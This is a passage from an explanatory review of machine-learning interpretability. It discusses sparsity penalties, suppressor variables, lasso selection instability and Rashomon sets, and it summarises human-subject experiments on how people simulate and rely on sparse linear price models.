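| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Neural network | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
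| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | Neural network | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |

For the logistic regressions, the gap between the methods almost disappeared. The mushroom results are practically equal, and on Spambase the ℓ1 penalty led to slightly less concentration but a smaller loss of accuracy. The penalty strength was 0.02 in both cases, close to the 0.029 per step that a λ of 200 represents in the synthetic test. Chalasani and colleagues now describe the ℓ1 penalty as almost as good for these models, although they still find that adversarial training gives a better overall trade-off when they vary ε and λ. Ribeiro and colleagues' results on the wheat data also suggest that the two methods are close.

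In the networks, by contrast, adversarial training concentrated attributions far more than the ℓ1 penalty did, by a factor of 15 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it did so with a smaller loss of accuracy. DeepSHAP, another method of dividing a prediction among its inputs, gave similar results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

These experiments don't show that adversarial training is a better way to apply the same penalty. In a linear model each weight belongs to one input, so a penalty on the weights directly limits how many inputs matter. A network's weights are spread over several layers, and a network with few non-zero weights can still respond to every pixel. Adversarial training acts like a penalty on the network's gradient with respect to its inputs. A more informative comparison would be with a method that penalises that gradient directly. Adversarial training also ran for 100,000 steps on MNIST and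 Fashion-MNIST, while the other methods ran for 25,000.

The ordinary models already had fairly concentrated attributions on some of these data sets, since most of an MNIST image is black, which makes an increase of 0.06 harder to interpret. In the examples that Chalasani and colleagues print, attributions visibly cover much less of the image after adversarial training. But Rudin and colleagues' doubts about image classifiers that use only a few pixels apply here too.

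### From concentration to explanation

Chalasani and colleagues present adversarial training as a way to make models more explainable, but neither version of the paper tested this with people, for example by asking them to predict a model's output, find an error or say which of two models was clearer. The researchers inferred the benefit from the concentration of weights and attributions. They argue that customers, data scientists and regulators would want a simple explanation of a decision, such as a refused loan, and that an explanation is simpler if it can leave out features with negligible effects.

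They also argue that adversarial training makes explanations more stable, so that a small change to an input doesn't change the explanation much. For linear models, they prove that the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on attributions. The penalty is the largest sum of absolute attributions that any change within ε can produce, with the unchanged input as the baseline. In the three-feature example from the previous section, the worst change raised the loss by 0.049, from 0.127 to 0.176. Dividing this increase in proportion to the sizes of the weights (2, −1 and 0.5) gives attributions of 0.028, 0.014 and 0.007.

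The proof is exact, but it applies to attributions for a change in the loss. An applicant who asks why a loan was refused wants an explanation of the prediction, and the proof covers that only if attributions for the prediction behave like attributions for the change in loss. Chalasani and colleagues argue informally that they do.

The advertising results are the closest of these tests to real use, but they offer little help in judging the explanations because the paper masks all the feature names to protect clients. A reader can see that the model for campaign 735 depends on fewer feature values than before, but not whether the remaining ones are sensible reasons to expect a response to an ad.

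## What a short list of weights can hide

A short model can mislead people about how its features relate to the outcome, even when all the feature names are visible. The weight on each feature depends on which other features the model includes, and the choice of features can change from one sample to the next.

### Correlated features left out of the model

Suppose an outcome y is exactly 2a + b, where a and b are standardised features with a correlation of 0.8. We can work out what happens if the model leaves out b:

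1. Because of the correlation, b = 0.8a + r, where r is the part of b that a can't predict. The variance of r is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.
2. Substituting this into the outcome gives y = 2a + 0.8a + r = 2.8a + r.
3. Least squares therefore puts a weight of 2.8 on a.
4. The variance of y is 2.8² + 0.36 = 8.2, so the short model loses 0.36/8.2, or about 4% of it.

The weight of 2.8 correctly describes the average difference in y between cases whose values of a differ by 1, which arises partly because cases with a higher a also tend to have a higher b. But if someone raises a by 1 and leaves b alone, y rises by only 2, so the short model overstates the effect by 40%. Omitting a feature adds its weight, multiplied by the correlation between the two features, to the remaining weight. If the omitted feature has a strong enough effect in the opposite direction, the sign of the remaining weight can change,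 as in Lipton's example of the flu vaccine.

Shrinkage adds a second distortion. The lasso removes b only when λ reaches 1.8, and by then it has shrunk the weight on a to 1. Best subset selection would also keep a, but with a weight of 2.8. Neither weight equals the effect of a.

The small loss of accuracy also depends on the correlation staying the same. If a and b were uncorrelated in a new population, the variance of the short model's errors would be 33% of the variance of y, while the full model would still be exact.

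Real analyses have similar problems. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, studied methods that estimate one effect and use the lasso to choose which other features to hold constant. They found that the lasso can leave out relevant features and substantially bias the estimate, even when the sample is large and few features matter. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, changed only how they coded the data, such as which value of a categorical feature was the baseline and so had no column. Such changes don't affect least-squares estimates. In three applications, they could move estimates from methods that assume sparsity by two standard errors or more, which is often enough to decide whether an analyst reports an effect.

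### Features that only cancel noise

A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel contains the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second contains only the heartbeat. The best model subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. Someone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains the signal.

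The suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Using both channels raises the correlation with the correct class from 0.83 to 0.92. Part of the difference in weight comes from the units, since the uninformative channel varies much less. When each weight is multiplied by its channel's standard deviation, the uninformative channel's weight is still about 0.43 times the other one.

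Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a formula for two-feature problems of this kind. If the informative feature has weight w₁, the suppressor's weight is

w₂ = −w₁ × c × s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The suppressor gets no weight if the noise is uncorrelated.

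Penalties don't reliably remove suppressors. Haufe and colleagues simulated a grid of brain measurements and compared the weights of three classifiers with the true pattern of activity. The ℓ1 penalty produced the shortest list of weights, but their correlation with the true pattern was 0.65, compared with 0.76 for a squared penalty and 0.44 for no penalty. All three classifiers put large weights on a corner of the grid that contained only interference.

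A method that does remove a suppressor may lose accuracy. If the signal and the heartbeat have equal variance, the first channel alone explains only half the variance in the signal.

Haufe and colleagues recommend calculating the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the heartbeat example, this covariance is zero for the second channel. In the simulation, these patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true patterns. For y = 2a + b, the weights are 2 and 1, but the covariances are 2.8 for a and 2.6 for b. The covariances show which features are related to the prediction, but a person needs the weights to calculate the prediction.

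### Unstable choices between similar features

When two features are nearly identical and equally useful, one will correlate slightly better with the outcome in any sample by chance. The lasso adds that one first, which leaves little for the second feature to explain, so the second often stays out of the model. In another sample, the lasso may select the second feature instead.

Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, measured how much the selected features can change. They used a Cox model, in which a weighted sum of features determines how quickly events such as deaths occur. Their data recorded the activity of 70 genes in 144 breast cancer patients, and the lasso selected four of the genes. They then simulated 500 new sets of outcomes for the same patients and ran the lasso on each with the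 same λ.

The lasso selected the same four genes in only three of 500 simulated data sets (0.6%), even though the simulated outcomes came from a model with exactly those four genes. Individual genes reappeared more often, from 48.6% of the data sets for the least stable of the four to 78.4% for the most stable. One of the four, IGFBP5.1, has a near-duplicate in the data, IGFBP5, with a correlation of 0.978.

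Requiring exactly the same list is a strict test, and lists can fail it for reasons other than substitution between similar genes. Schemet and colleagues chose λ for predictive accuracy, which tends to make the lasso include useless features. In separate simulations with 32 settings, the lasso almost never missed a useful feature but added 5.9 useless ones on average, so it found exactly the right set only 2.1% of the time.

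Ignoring the selection step also makes weights look more certain than they are. In the simulations, intervals meant to contain the true weight 90% of the time did so only 68% of the time when they were calculated as if the selected features had been fixed in advance. Repeating the selection in each simulated data set raised this to 87%. For IGFBP5.1, the interval ran from 0.12 to 0.52 without repeating the selection and from −0.09 to 0.72 with it, so even the sign of the weight is uncertain.

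Stability selection uses this kind of repetition to choose features. The analyst draws many random subsamples of the data, runs the selection method on each, and keeps the features that are selected often enough. The software in *RobustModelMaker* (2026), for example, requires a feature to be selected in at least 70% of the subsamples by default.

Keeping only the features that are selected most often can penalise useful features that have close substitutes. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) describes a proof by Faletto and Bien about two highly correlated features that matter equally and a third that matters less. As the sample grows, the lasso selects each of the first two about half the time and the third almost always. A 70% cutoff would then keep the least useful feature and discard the two best. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*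 (2025) proposes a measure that avoids this by also giving a feature credit when the selected features can nearly reproduce it.

### Many short models that predict equally well

Even within a single sample, many different short models may predict almost equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind whose loss is within a small tolerance of the lowest possible loss. Breiman (2001) introduced the name to statistics in *Statistical Modeling*, taking it from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

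Liu and Lodi used their solver to collect the 1,000 best logistic regression models with ten features on simulated data. All had losses within 10% of the lowest. The data had 1,000 features, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, and only every hundredth feature had a real effect. The features that appeared most often in the models were mostly those with real effects, but feature 599 took the place of feature 600. The two had similar importance scores, so the data gave little reason to prefer feature 600.

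Liu and Lodi suggest reporting how often each feature appears in the set, and the smallest and largest increases in loss from removing its contribution. These ranges can be very wide. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) examined a Rashomon set of decision trees, which predict by applying a series of tests. In most of the trees, the importance of having no prior offences was close to either zero or one. A reader who saw only one of these trees could conclude that this feature matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the tree.

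Rudin argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that when there are many good models (a large Rashomon set), the set is likely to include simple ones, so people often don't have to give up accuracy to get one. This is a good reason to look for a short model, but when many models are good, the features in the chosen one may not be the only ones that would have worked. An expert could choose among the models using knowledge that isn't in the data.

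### Understanding the model and understanding the world

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that suppressors refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. Defenders of short models can reply that a sparse model's weights describe its own calculation exactly, and that the mistake is to treat them as facts about the world. The prediction does rise by 2.8 when feature *a* rises by 1. This reply applies only when the list is the whole model, because the largest few weights of a dense model can be a poor summary of what it computes. How well the reply works also depends on what the reader wants to do with the model.

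The reply holds fully for simulation and "what if" questions, because their answers don't depend on whether a weight reflects a real effect, cancels noise, or would have been different in another sample.

A short list of weights only partly helps someone who wants to change a decision. A rejected loan applicant can use the weights to find out which changes would get the loan approved. But Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that those changes may not make the applicant any more likely to repay. The weights also can't show why the bank used this model instead of an equally accurate one that would have approved the loan. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can often disagree about individual cases, which makes such decisions look arbitrary.

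The reply is less helpful for detecting errors. In an unusual case where a is 1 and b is −1, the outcome is 1 but the short model predicts 2.8. Readers can catch this error only if they already know that b matters, because b isn't in the model.

Suppressors can cause the opposite problem, making a good model look wrong. In an example from the 2024 paper by Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, an accurate model may need a weight on age to correct for this. A doctor who knows that age doesn't affect the disease might reject the model because of that weight. The negative weight on total rooms in one model of New York apartment prices could similarly confuse a buyer.

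The reply is also inadequate for someone checking whether a model discriminates. Suppose b in the first example is a protected attribute such as sex, coded as a number. Leaving it out gives it a weight of zero, but the weight on a rises from 2 to 2.8 to compensate, and the correlation between the predictions and b falls only from 0.91 to 0.80. A non-zero weight on b can also mislead, because the model may be using b to remove b's influence from another feature. Haufe and colleagues say that telling these cases apart requires knowing how the data arose, which the weights don't show. They accept, however, that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate.

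The reply does not answer the objection for the analyst Tibshirani had in mind, who wants to know which effects are strongest, because that is a question about the world. Kolesár and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares for estimating effects unless the number of features is close to or greater than the number of cases. They found that it gives more robust conclusions with little loss of precision, even though it keeps every feature in the model.

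## Experiments with two-feature and eight-feature price models

Seeing a short list of a model's weights may not help people use the model better, even if the list describes its calculation exactly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, using the New York apartment prices. They pre-registered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They varied how many features the model used and, separately, whether people could see its weights. These two factors turned out to have different effects, which could not have been separated by comparing only a short model with visible weights and a long one with hidden weights.

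### The design

For Experiment 1, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups had a model to help them. It used either two or eight features and was either clear (showing its weights and predictions) or a black box (showing only its predictions). The fifth group had no model.

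The eight-feature model kept the intercept of the two-feature model and its weights for bathrooms and floor area. The researchers then fitted weights for the other six features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Each model explained 82% of the variance in prices. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and the researchers chose typical apartments on which the rounded predictions agreed. For one apartment, the two-feature model predicted $1,015,000 and the eight-feature model predicted $957,560, so everyone with a model saw $1,000,000. Any difference in how people treated these apartments must come from how the models were presented.

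Everyone saw all eight feature values of every apartment, so the shorter model reduced only the number of weights on the screen. People with the two-feature model had facts that their model left out, which psychologists call the "broken leg problem". A model may predict well how often someone goes to the movies, but we should overrule it if we know that the person has just broken a leg. This situation is common in practice. For example, a doctor who uses a short cancer score can also look at the whole mammogram.

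Participants first practised on ten apartments. For each, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the sale price and then learned the actual price. Next, they saw twelve new apartments without feedback. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The first ten of the twelve were typical, and the last two were unusual.

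The researchers predicted that people would simulate the clear two-feature model best and follow it more closely than the eight-feature black box on typical apartments. For unusual apartments, they predicted only that the groups would differ. Privately, they expected people who saw the weights to correct more of the model's errors.

### Simulation improved but following did not

The table gives the averages for Experiment 1. The first three rows cover the ten typical apartments, and the last row covers the apartment with three bathrooms.

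| | Clear, 2 features | Clear, 8 features | Black box, 2 features | Black box, 8 features | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Distance of own estimate from the model's prediction | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Distance of own estimate from the sale price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |
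| Estimated price of the three-bathroom apartment | $1.48 million | $1.38 million | $1.36 million | $1.25 million | – |

The clear two-feature group was much better at simulation than the other three groups with a model (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). The t statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups did not truly differ.

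The effect of showing people the model's weights depended on how many features it used. Showing the weights reduced people's simulation error by $74,000 when there were two features, but increased it by $22,000 when there were eight. Using two features instead of eight reduced the error by $129,000 when people could see the weights, but by only $33,000 when they couldn't. The shorter model therefore made simulation easier mostly because it gave people weights they could use.

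Even so, few people in the best group can have done the arithmetic for every apartment. Doing it correctly would have put them within $50,000 of the rounded prediction, but their average error was $132,000. Participants earned a flat $2.50, so they had no financial reason to calculate carefully.

Being better able to simulate the model didn't lead people to follow it more closely. The final predictions of the clear two-feature group differed from the model's by $155,000 on average, compared with $151,000 for the eight-feature black-box group (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). The researchers chose a sample large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Based on the t statistic, any true advantage for the clear two-feature model was probably no more than about $10,000.

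Most participants would have made smaller errors if they had copied the model's predictions. The two-feature model was off by about $178,000 on average across the ten apartments, less than the average error of any group. Having a model reduced people's errors by roughly $95,000, while the way it was presented changed them by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

People in the clear two-feature group reported more confidence in the model than people with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their estimates didn't reflect this, and the difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

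### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet was invented to exploit the $350,000 that both models add per bathroom. The two-feature model would predict a price of $816,000 if the apartment had one bathroom, but it predicts $1,516,000 with three. The eight-feature model predicts $1,475,960. Both predictions round to $1,500,000, which is the figure shown to every participant who had a model.

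People who saw the weights corrected this price less, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Their estimates averaged about $1.43 million, compared with $1.31 million for people who saw only predictions. The planned test compared how far each person's estimate was from the model's prediction, and the difference was significant (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003; F is a statistic for comparing groups).

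The apartment is made up, so its correct price is unknown. A price of $1.5 million is almost certainly too high, but an ordinary one-bedroom apartment of 788 square feet in the same data sold for $1,170,000, so the ideal correction may not be very large.

The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, although the two-feature model predicts $1,190,000 and the eight-feature model $1,099,550. People who saw the weights made larger errors about the sale price (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001), but the four groups didn't differ significantly in their distance from the model's prediction (p = 0.379). These results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the sale price and the prediction gets closer to one as it gets further from the other. Estimates outside that range must account for the mismatch. Distance from the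 model is the same for an estimate $200,000 above the prediction as for one $200,000 below it, although only the lower estimate is a correction towards the sale price. In Experiment 4 the researchers avoided this problem by recording the direction of each difference.

### The same experiment at ordinary prices

People who don't know New York's unusual prices might hesitate to overrule a model. For Experiment 2, the researchers therefore divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to the American median. They recruited 750 new people.

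The main results were the same. The clear two-feature group was the best at simulation (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001) and followed the model no more closely than the eight-feature black-box group (p = 0.626). This time the researchers had predicted that people who saw the weights would correct the model less, and they did. The model now priced the three-bathroom apartment at about $150,000, and estimates averaged about $141,000 for people who saw the weights and $127,000 for those who didn't (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001).

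The replication makes it very unlikely that the first result was a fluke. But it used the same apartments, so it can't show whether the harm extends to other kinds of error.

### Weight of advice

The distance between a person's estimate and the model's prediction is an imperfect measure of influence, because someone who already agreed with the model will be close to it without having changed their mind. Experiment 3 therefore used weight of advice, a standard measure in research on how people take advice:

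|final estimate − initial estimate| / |model's prediction − initial estimate|

If someone first estimates $1,200,000, sees a prediction of $1,600,000 and settles on $1,400,000, the weight of advice is 200,000/400,000 = 0.5. It would be 1 if they adopted the prediction and 0 if they ignored it. The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the prediction, so the researchers left those cases out. It also does not reflect the direction of the change, so a final estimate of $1,000,000 would score 0.5 too.

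In a small pilot, people considered one apartment at a time, giving an initial estimate, seeing the model and its prediction, and then revising their estimate. The clear two-feature group's initial estimates were closer to the model's predictions than the other groups' estimates were, even though nobody had seen those predictions yet (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The group had apparently learned the weights from earlier apartments and begun to use them. Such learning is a benefit of a short, clear model, but it spoils the measure, which needs initial estimates that the model hasn't influenced. In the main experiment, the 999 people whose answers the researchers analysed gave initial estimates for all twelve apartments before they heard of any model.

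The planned comparison again found no significant difference in the weight of advice, which was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box (p = 0.205). A fifth group saw the black-box predictions labeled "Human Expert" and gave them about the same weight, 0.61.

However, the planned comparison changes both the number of features and whether people can see the weights. The appendix separates the two effects. Both clear models scored 0.64, while the black boxes scored 0.55 with two features and 0.60 with eight. Showing the weights made a significant difference (p = 0.001), but the number of features did not (p = 0.15). In this experiment, people gave a model more influence when they could see how it worked, which helps when the model is more accurate than they are about an apartment.

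Seeing the weights also no longer made people significantly worse at correcting the model's overly high prices for the two odd apartments (p = 0.337 and p = 0.847).

### Overload, anchoring and a warning

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the harm appeared in the first two experiments but not in the third. One is that a screen full of weights may overload people with information and distract them from the apartment, so that they don't notice its three bathrooms. In Experiment 3, people had already studied every apartment before the weights appeared.

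The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who could simulate the model well saw a high number. People with a black box tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, and this low guess may have helped them. In Experiment 3, people saw their own initial estimate instead.

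For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited 800 people, used only the two-feature model and removed the simulation step, so participants had no earlier guess to anchor on. Two of the apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. One was the apartment described earlier, and the other had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet and a model price of $1,140,000. Half the participants saw a message on these two apartments that pointed out the unusual combination and asked them to take it into account.

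| Average estimate | Clear, no message | Black box, no message | Clear, with message | Black box, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected less on both apartments (p < 0.001 for each). With the message, the difference was not significant on either (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101). It disappeared on the larger apartment but shrank by only about half on the smaller one. A direct test of whether the message changed the difference would be stronger evidence than comparing a significant result with a non-significant one.

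The harm appeared even without a guess on the screen, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain it. The result fits overload better, but doesn't prove it. The message told people what was odd and also asked them to act on it, so it could have worked even if they had already noticed the bathrooms. Alternatively, the weights may have made the high price look justified, because people could see that three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to more than a million dollars. The researchers didn't record where people looked or ask them to explain their reasoning, and they acknowledge that they can't say whether participants understood why the model was wrong.

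"Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" suggests flagging unusual cases automatically, asking people for their own estimate before they see the model, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. Experiments 3 and 4 offer some support for the first two suggestions, but these experiments did not test the third.

### Feature count and visible weights

The researchers dropped the eight-feature model from Experiment 4 because the number of features had not seemed to have a strong effect on error detection. Their appendix gives a separate p value for each factor:

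| Outcome | Factor | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | Number of features | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | Not measured |
| | Showing the weights | < 0.001 | 0.006 | Not measured |
| Distance from the model, typical apartments | Number of features | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| | Showing the weights | 0.016 | 0.069 | 0.041 |
| Distance from the model, three-bathroom apartment | Number of features | 0.29 | 0.045 | 0.001 |
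| | Showing the weights | 0.003 | < 0.001 | 0.84 |

On typical apartments, the number of features made no detectable difference to how closely people followed the model. People who saw the model's weights followed it less closely in Experiment 1 but more closely in Experiment 3, where participants had made their own estimates first.

For the three-bathroom apartment, "no strong effect" describes Experiment 1 fairly but fits Experiments 2 and 3 less well. In the first two experiments, the two-feature groups gave slightly higher prices, so if anything they corrected the model less. In Experiment 3, the number of features mattered more than whether the weights were visible, but the test shows only that the groups differed, not which of them corrected more. These are a few tests among many, all on one invented apartment. Still, nothing in the first two experiments suggests that a shorter model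 helps people catch this error, and Experiment 4 couldn't answer the question because it had no eight-feature model.

After seeing the results of Experiment 4, the researchers went back to the first two experiments and compared the clear eight-feature group with the other groups that had a model. It did worst on three measures:

- Its guesses of the model's predictions were the least accurate (p < 0.001 in both experiments).
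- Its estimates were the furthest from the model's predictions on typical apartments (p = 0.018 and p = 0.012).
- Its estimates were also the furthest from the sale prices (p = 0.007 and p < 0.001).

This suggests that showing people a long list of weights can be worse than showing them none, and it is the best evidence in these data for keeping a clear model short. But the researchers chose the comparison after looking at the data, and the differences were small except in simulation. In Experiment 2, the largest difference in prediction error between groups was $4,000, or about 3% of the average price. The second finding also did not reappear in Experiment 3, where the clear eight-feature group gave the model as much weight as any other group did and stayed closer to it than either black-box group.

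### How far the results reach

All four experiments used the same model, or a scaled copy of it, and the same few odd apartments. The larger model had only eight features, so the results can't show what happens when a model has 50 weights. They also can't show what happens when removing features makes a model less accurate, because the researchers deliberately made the two models agree. The choice of features may also have mattered. People might have found bedrooms and bathrooms a more natural pair than bathrooms and floor area, and the eight-feature model's negative weight on total rooms may have looked like a mistake.

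The participants were lay people who priced a dozen apartments for a small fee. Experts might notice an odd case more easily, but expertise doesn't guarantee careful use of explanations. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners, some of whom were given interpretability tools. Those with the tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The tools were not short linear models, but the result gives little reason to assume that professionals would have avoided the problem.

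Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also worried that the two-feature model may have looked too simple to people who could see six more facts about each apartment. Perhaps participants would have trusted it more if they had known that the other six features added almost no accuracy. Research on business forecasts makes this plausible. In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues gave participants forecasting advice from a simple but optimal algorithm. Explaining the algorithm's principles improved participants' understanding, but they valued the advice less, used it less and performed worse. In later experiments, reported in *The risk of algorithm transparency* (2022), the researchers gave people identical advice from algorithms of different complexity. People who thought an algorithm too simple used it much less.

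The apartment experiments provide only weak support for the worry that a short model looks too simple. If the short model had looked too simple, people who saw its two weights should have given it less influence than people who saw eight, but the weight of advice was 0.64 in both groups. Only the black boxes showed a gap in the expected direction, 0.55 with two features and 0.60 with eight, and the overall effect of the number of features was not significant.

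### Later experiments

Experiment 2 remains the closest replication of the design. Other researchers have changed the task, the model or both.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether the advantage of few features would carry over to a different task. They showed 796 people on Mechanical Turk bar charts of the most important features in two models of Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Participants had to say which model would be more accurate. The correct answer was always the New York model, because the test listings came from there. The number of features shown, which ranged from one to 19, had no detectable effect on the answers.

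This is weaker evidence against short explanations than it seems, because participants were right only about 55% of the time overall, and those whose charts contained random numbers did equally well. If hardly anyone could do the task, the number of features was unlikely to affect accuracy. The result does support Dinu and colleagues' narrower point that success at simulation may not predict success at choosing between models.

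More recent work has focused on the harm of showing people how a model works. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compared decisions made with a black box and with an interpretable model. It accounted for each person's prior beliefs to calculate how much reliance would have been reasonable. Interpretable models led some people to rely on them too much, and the amount of overreliance varied between models that most researchers would call equally interpretable. This agrees with the three-bathroom result and avoids one of its weaknesses, the lack of a correct answer.

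The way a model is presented can affect how people use it, even when the model itself doesn't change. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented one model in two equivalent ways, as a score that adds up weights and as a set of logical rules. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced its whole-number weights with decimals, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Whole-number weights make the score easier to add up, but they may also have led people to accept its answer too readily.

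A field experiment offers some support for the idea that an explanation can distract people from the case. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave counselors at a public employment service a model that predicted which job seekers were at risk of long-term unemployment. The counselors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature about which they held a conflicting belief. The researchers argue that such a feature draws attention away from other relevant ones. If they are right, whether an explanation distracts people depends on which features it shows, and even a short one can do so.

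Explanations don't always do harm. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no benefit from listing important features, compared with giving the advice alone. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped people reject wrong advice in some situations. They argue that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. Participants in the apartment experiments earned the same amount whether or not they checked the model's price against the apartment, so showing the weights might do less harm if participants were paid for accuracy.

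## Experiments on working out a linear model's output

In the apartment experiments, people were best at simulating a two-feature model whose weights they could see, but few seem to have done the arithmetic. Other researchers have tested the arithmetic directly, changed the scale of the output, shown the weights in a chart, or hidden them before the test. Participants made many mistakes even with two features, often because of the form of the question or the display rather than the number of weights.

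### Doing the calculation by hand

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person worked out the output of three models by hand: a decision tree drawn as a flow chart, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The researchers trained the models on invented data with two, three or five features, labeled only with letters so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject. For the logistic regression, participants filled in a form with a blank for each product and each total.

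They then saw the same model with one feature changed and had to give the new answer, without new blanks to fill in. The researchers chose the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time on each question. They analyzed the answers of 930 people who had passed a simple addition test and said they had made a full effort.

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
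|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

People did better with the tree than with logistic regression or the network. They did significantly better with logistic regression than with the network on the changed input (p = 0.003), but not on the original one.

An accuracy of 64% is low for a calculation with every step written out. If everyone who couldn't do the calculation guessed, only about 27% of participants could do it, since 27% plus half of the remaining 73% is about 64%. The same reasoning gives 54% for the tree and 20% for the network. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't understand the two tasks that involved arithmetic.

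The form also required an unnecessary last step, in which participants had to raise 2.7 (an approximation of e) to a power. They could have answered the question from the sign of the total, since a total of zero gives a probability of 0.5.

The researchers predicted how hard a model is to run by counting the operations a computer performs on the input. In a decision tree, each question takes three operations: fetching a value, comparing it with a cutoff, and checking whether the path has ended. A path through five questions took 17 operations, and one through ten took 32. In a logistic regression, the count is the same for every input and rises with the number of features.

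People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy fell clearly with the count only for trees. Logistic regression showed no clear trend, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that people simulate a two-feature model more accurately than a five-feature one. But the range was narrow, because the researchers dropped their plan to include data with ten features when people in a pilot took too long. They suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, but only their networks were that large, so the type of model could have caused the difficulty.

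The count has another weakness as a measure of sparse models. One of the printed forms includes a line for a feature with a weight of zero. A person can see at once that this line adds nothing, but a program that multiplies every feature by its weight still performs the multiplication. Zero weights therefore lower the count only if someone removes those features first.

Participants spent much less time on the changed input than on the original, which suggests that they didn't repeat the whole calculation. With a linear model, they could adjust the old total instead.

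### Weights on a log-odds scale

People answering a yes-or-no question don't have to work out how far the probability will move, which is one of the main difficulties of logistic regression. The model's weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Adding one unit to a feature with weight w multiplies the odds by e^w, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability.

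Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give an example with a weight of 1.61, which multiplies the odds by about 5. For someone with a risk of 0.10, the calculation is:

1. The odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111.
2. One more unit of the feature multiplies them by 5, giving 0.556.
3. The new risk is 0.556/(1 + 0.556), or 0.357.

The first person's risk rises by 0.257. For a second person, whose risk starts at 0.25, the same change raises the odds from 0.333 to 1.667 and the risk to 0.625, an increase of 0.375. At a starting risk of 0.90, it would add only 0.08. If a bank treats anyone with a risk of 0.5 or more as high-risk, the change moves the second person into that group but not the first. Removing other features doesn't help, because the size of the increase depends on the starting risk even in a model with a single feature.

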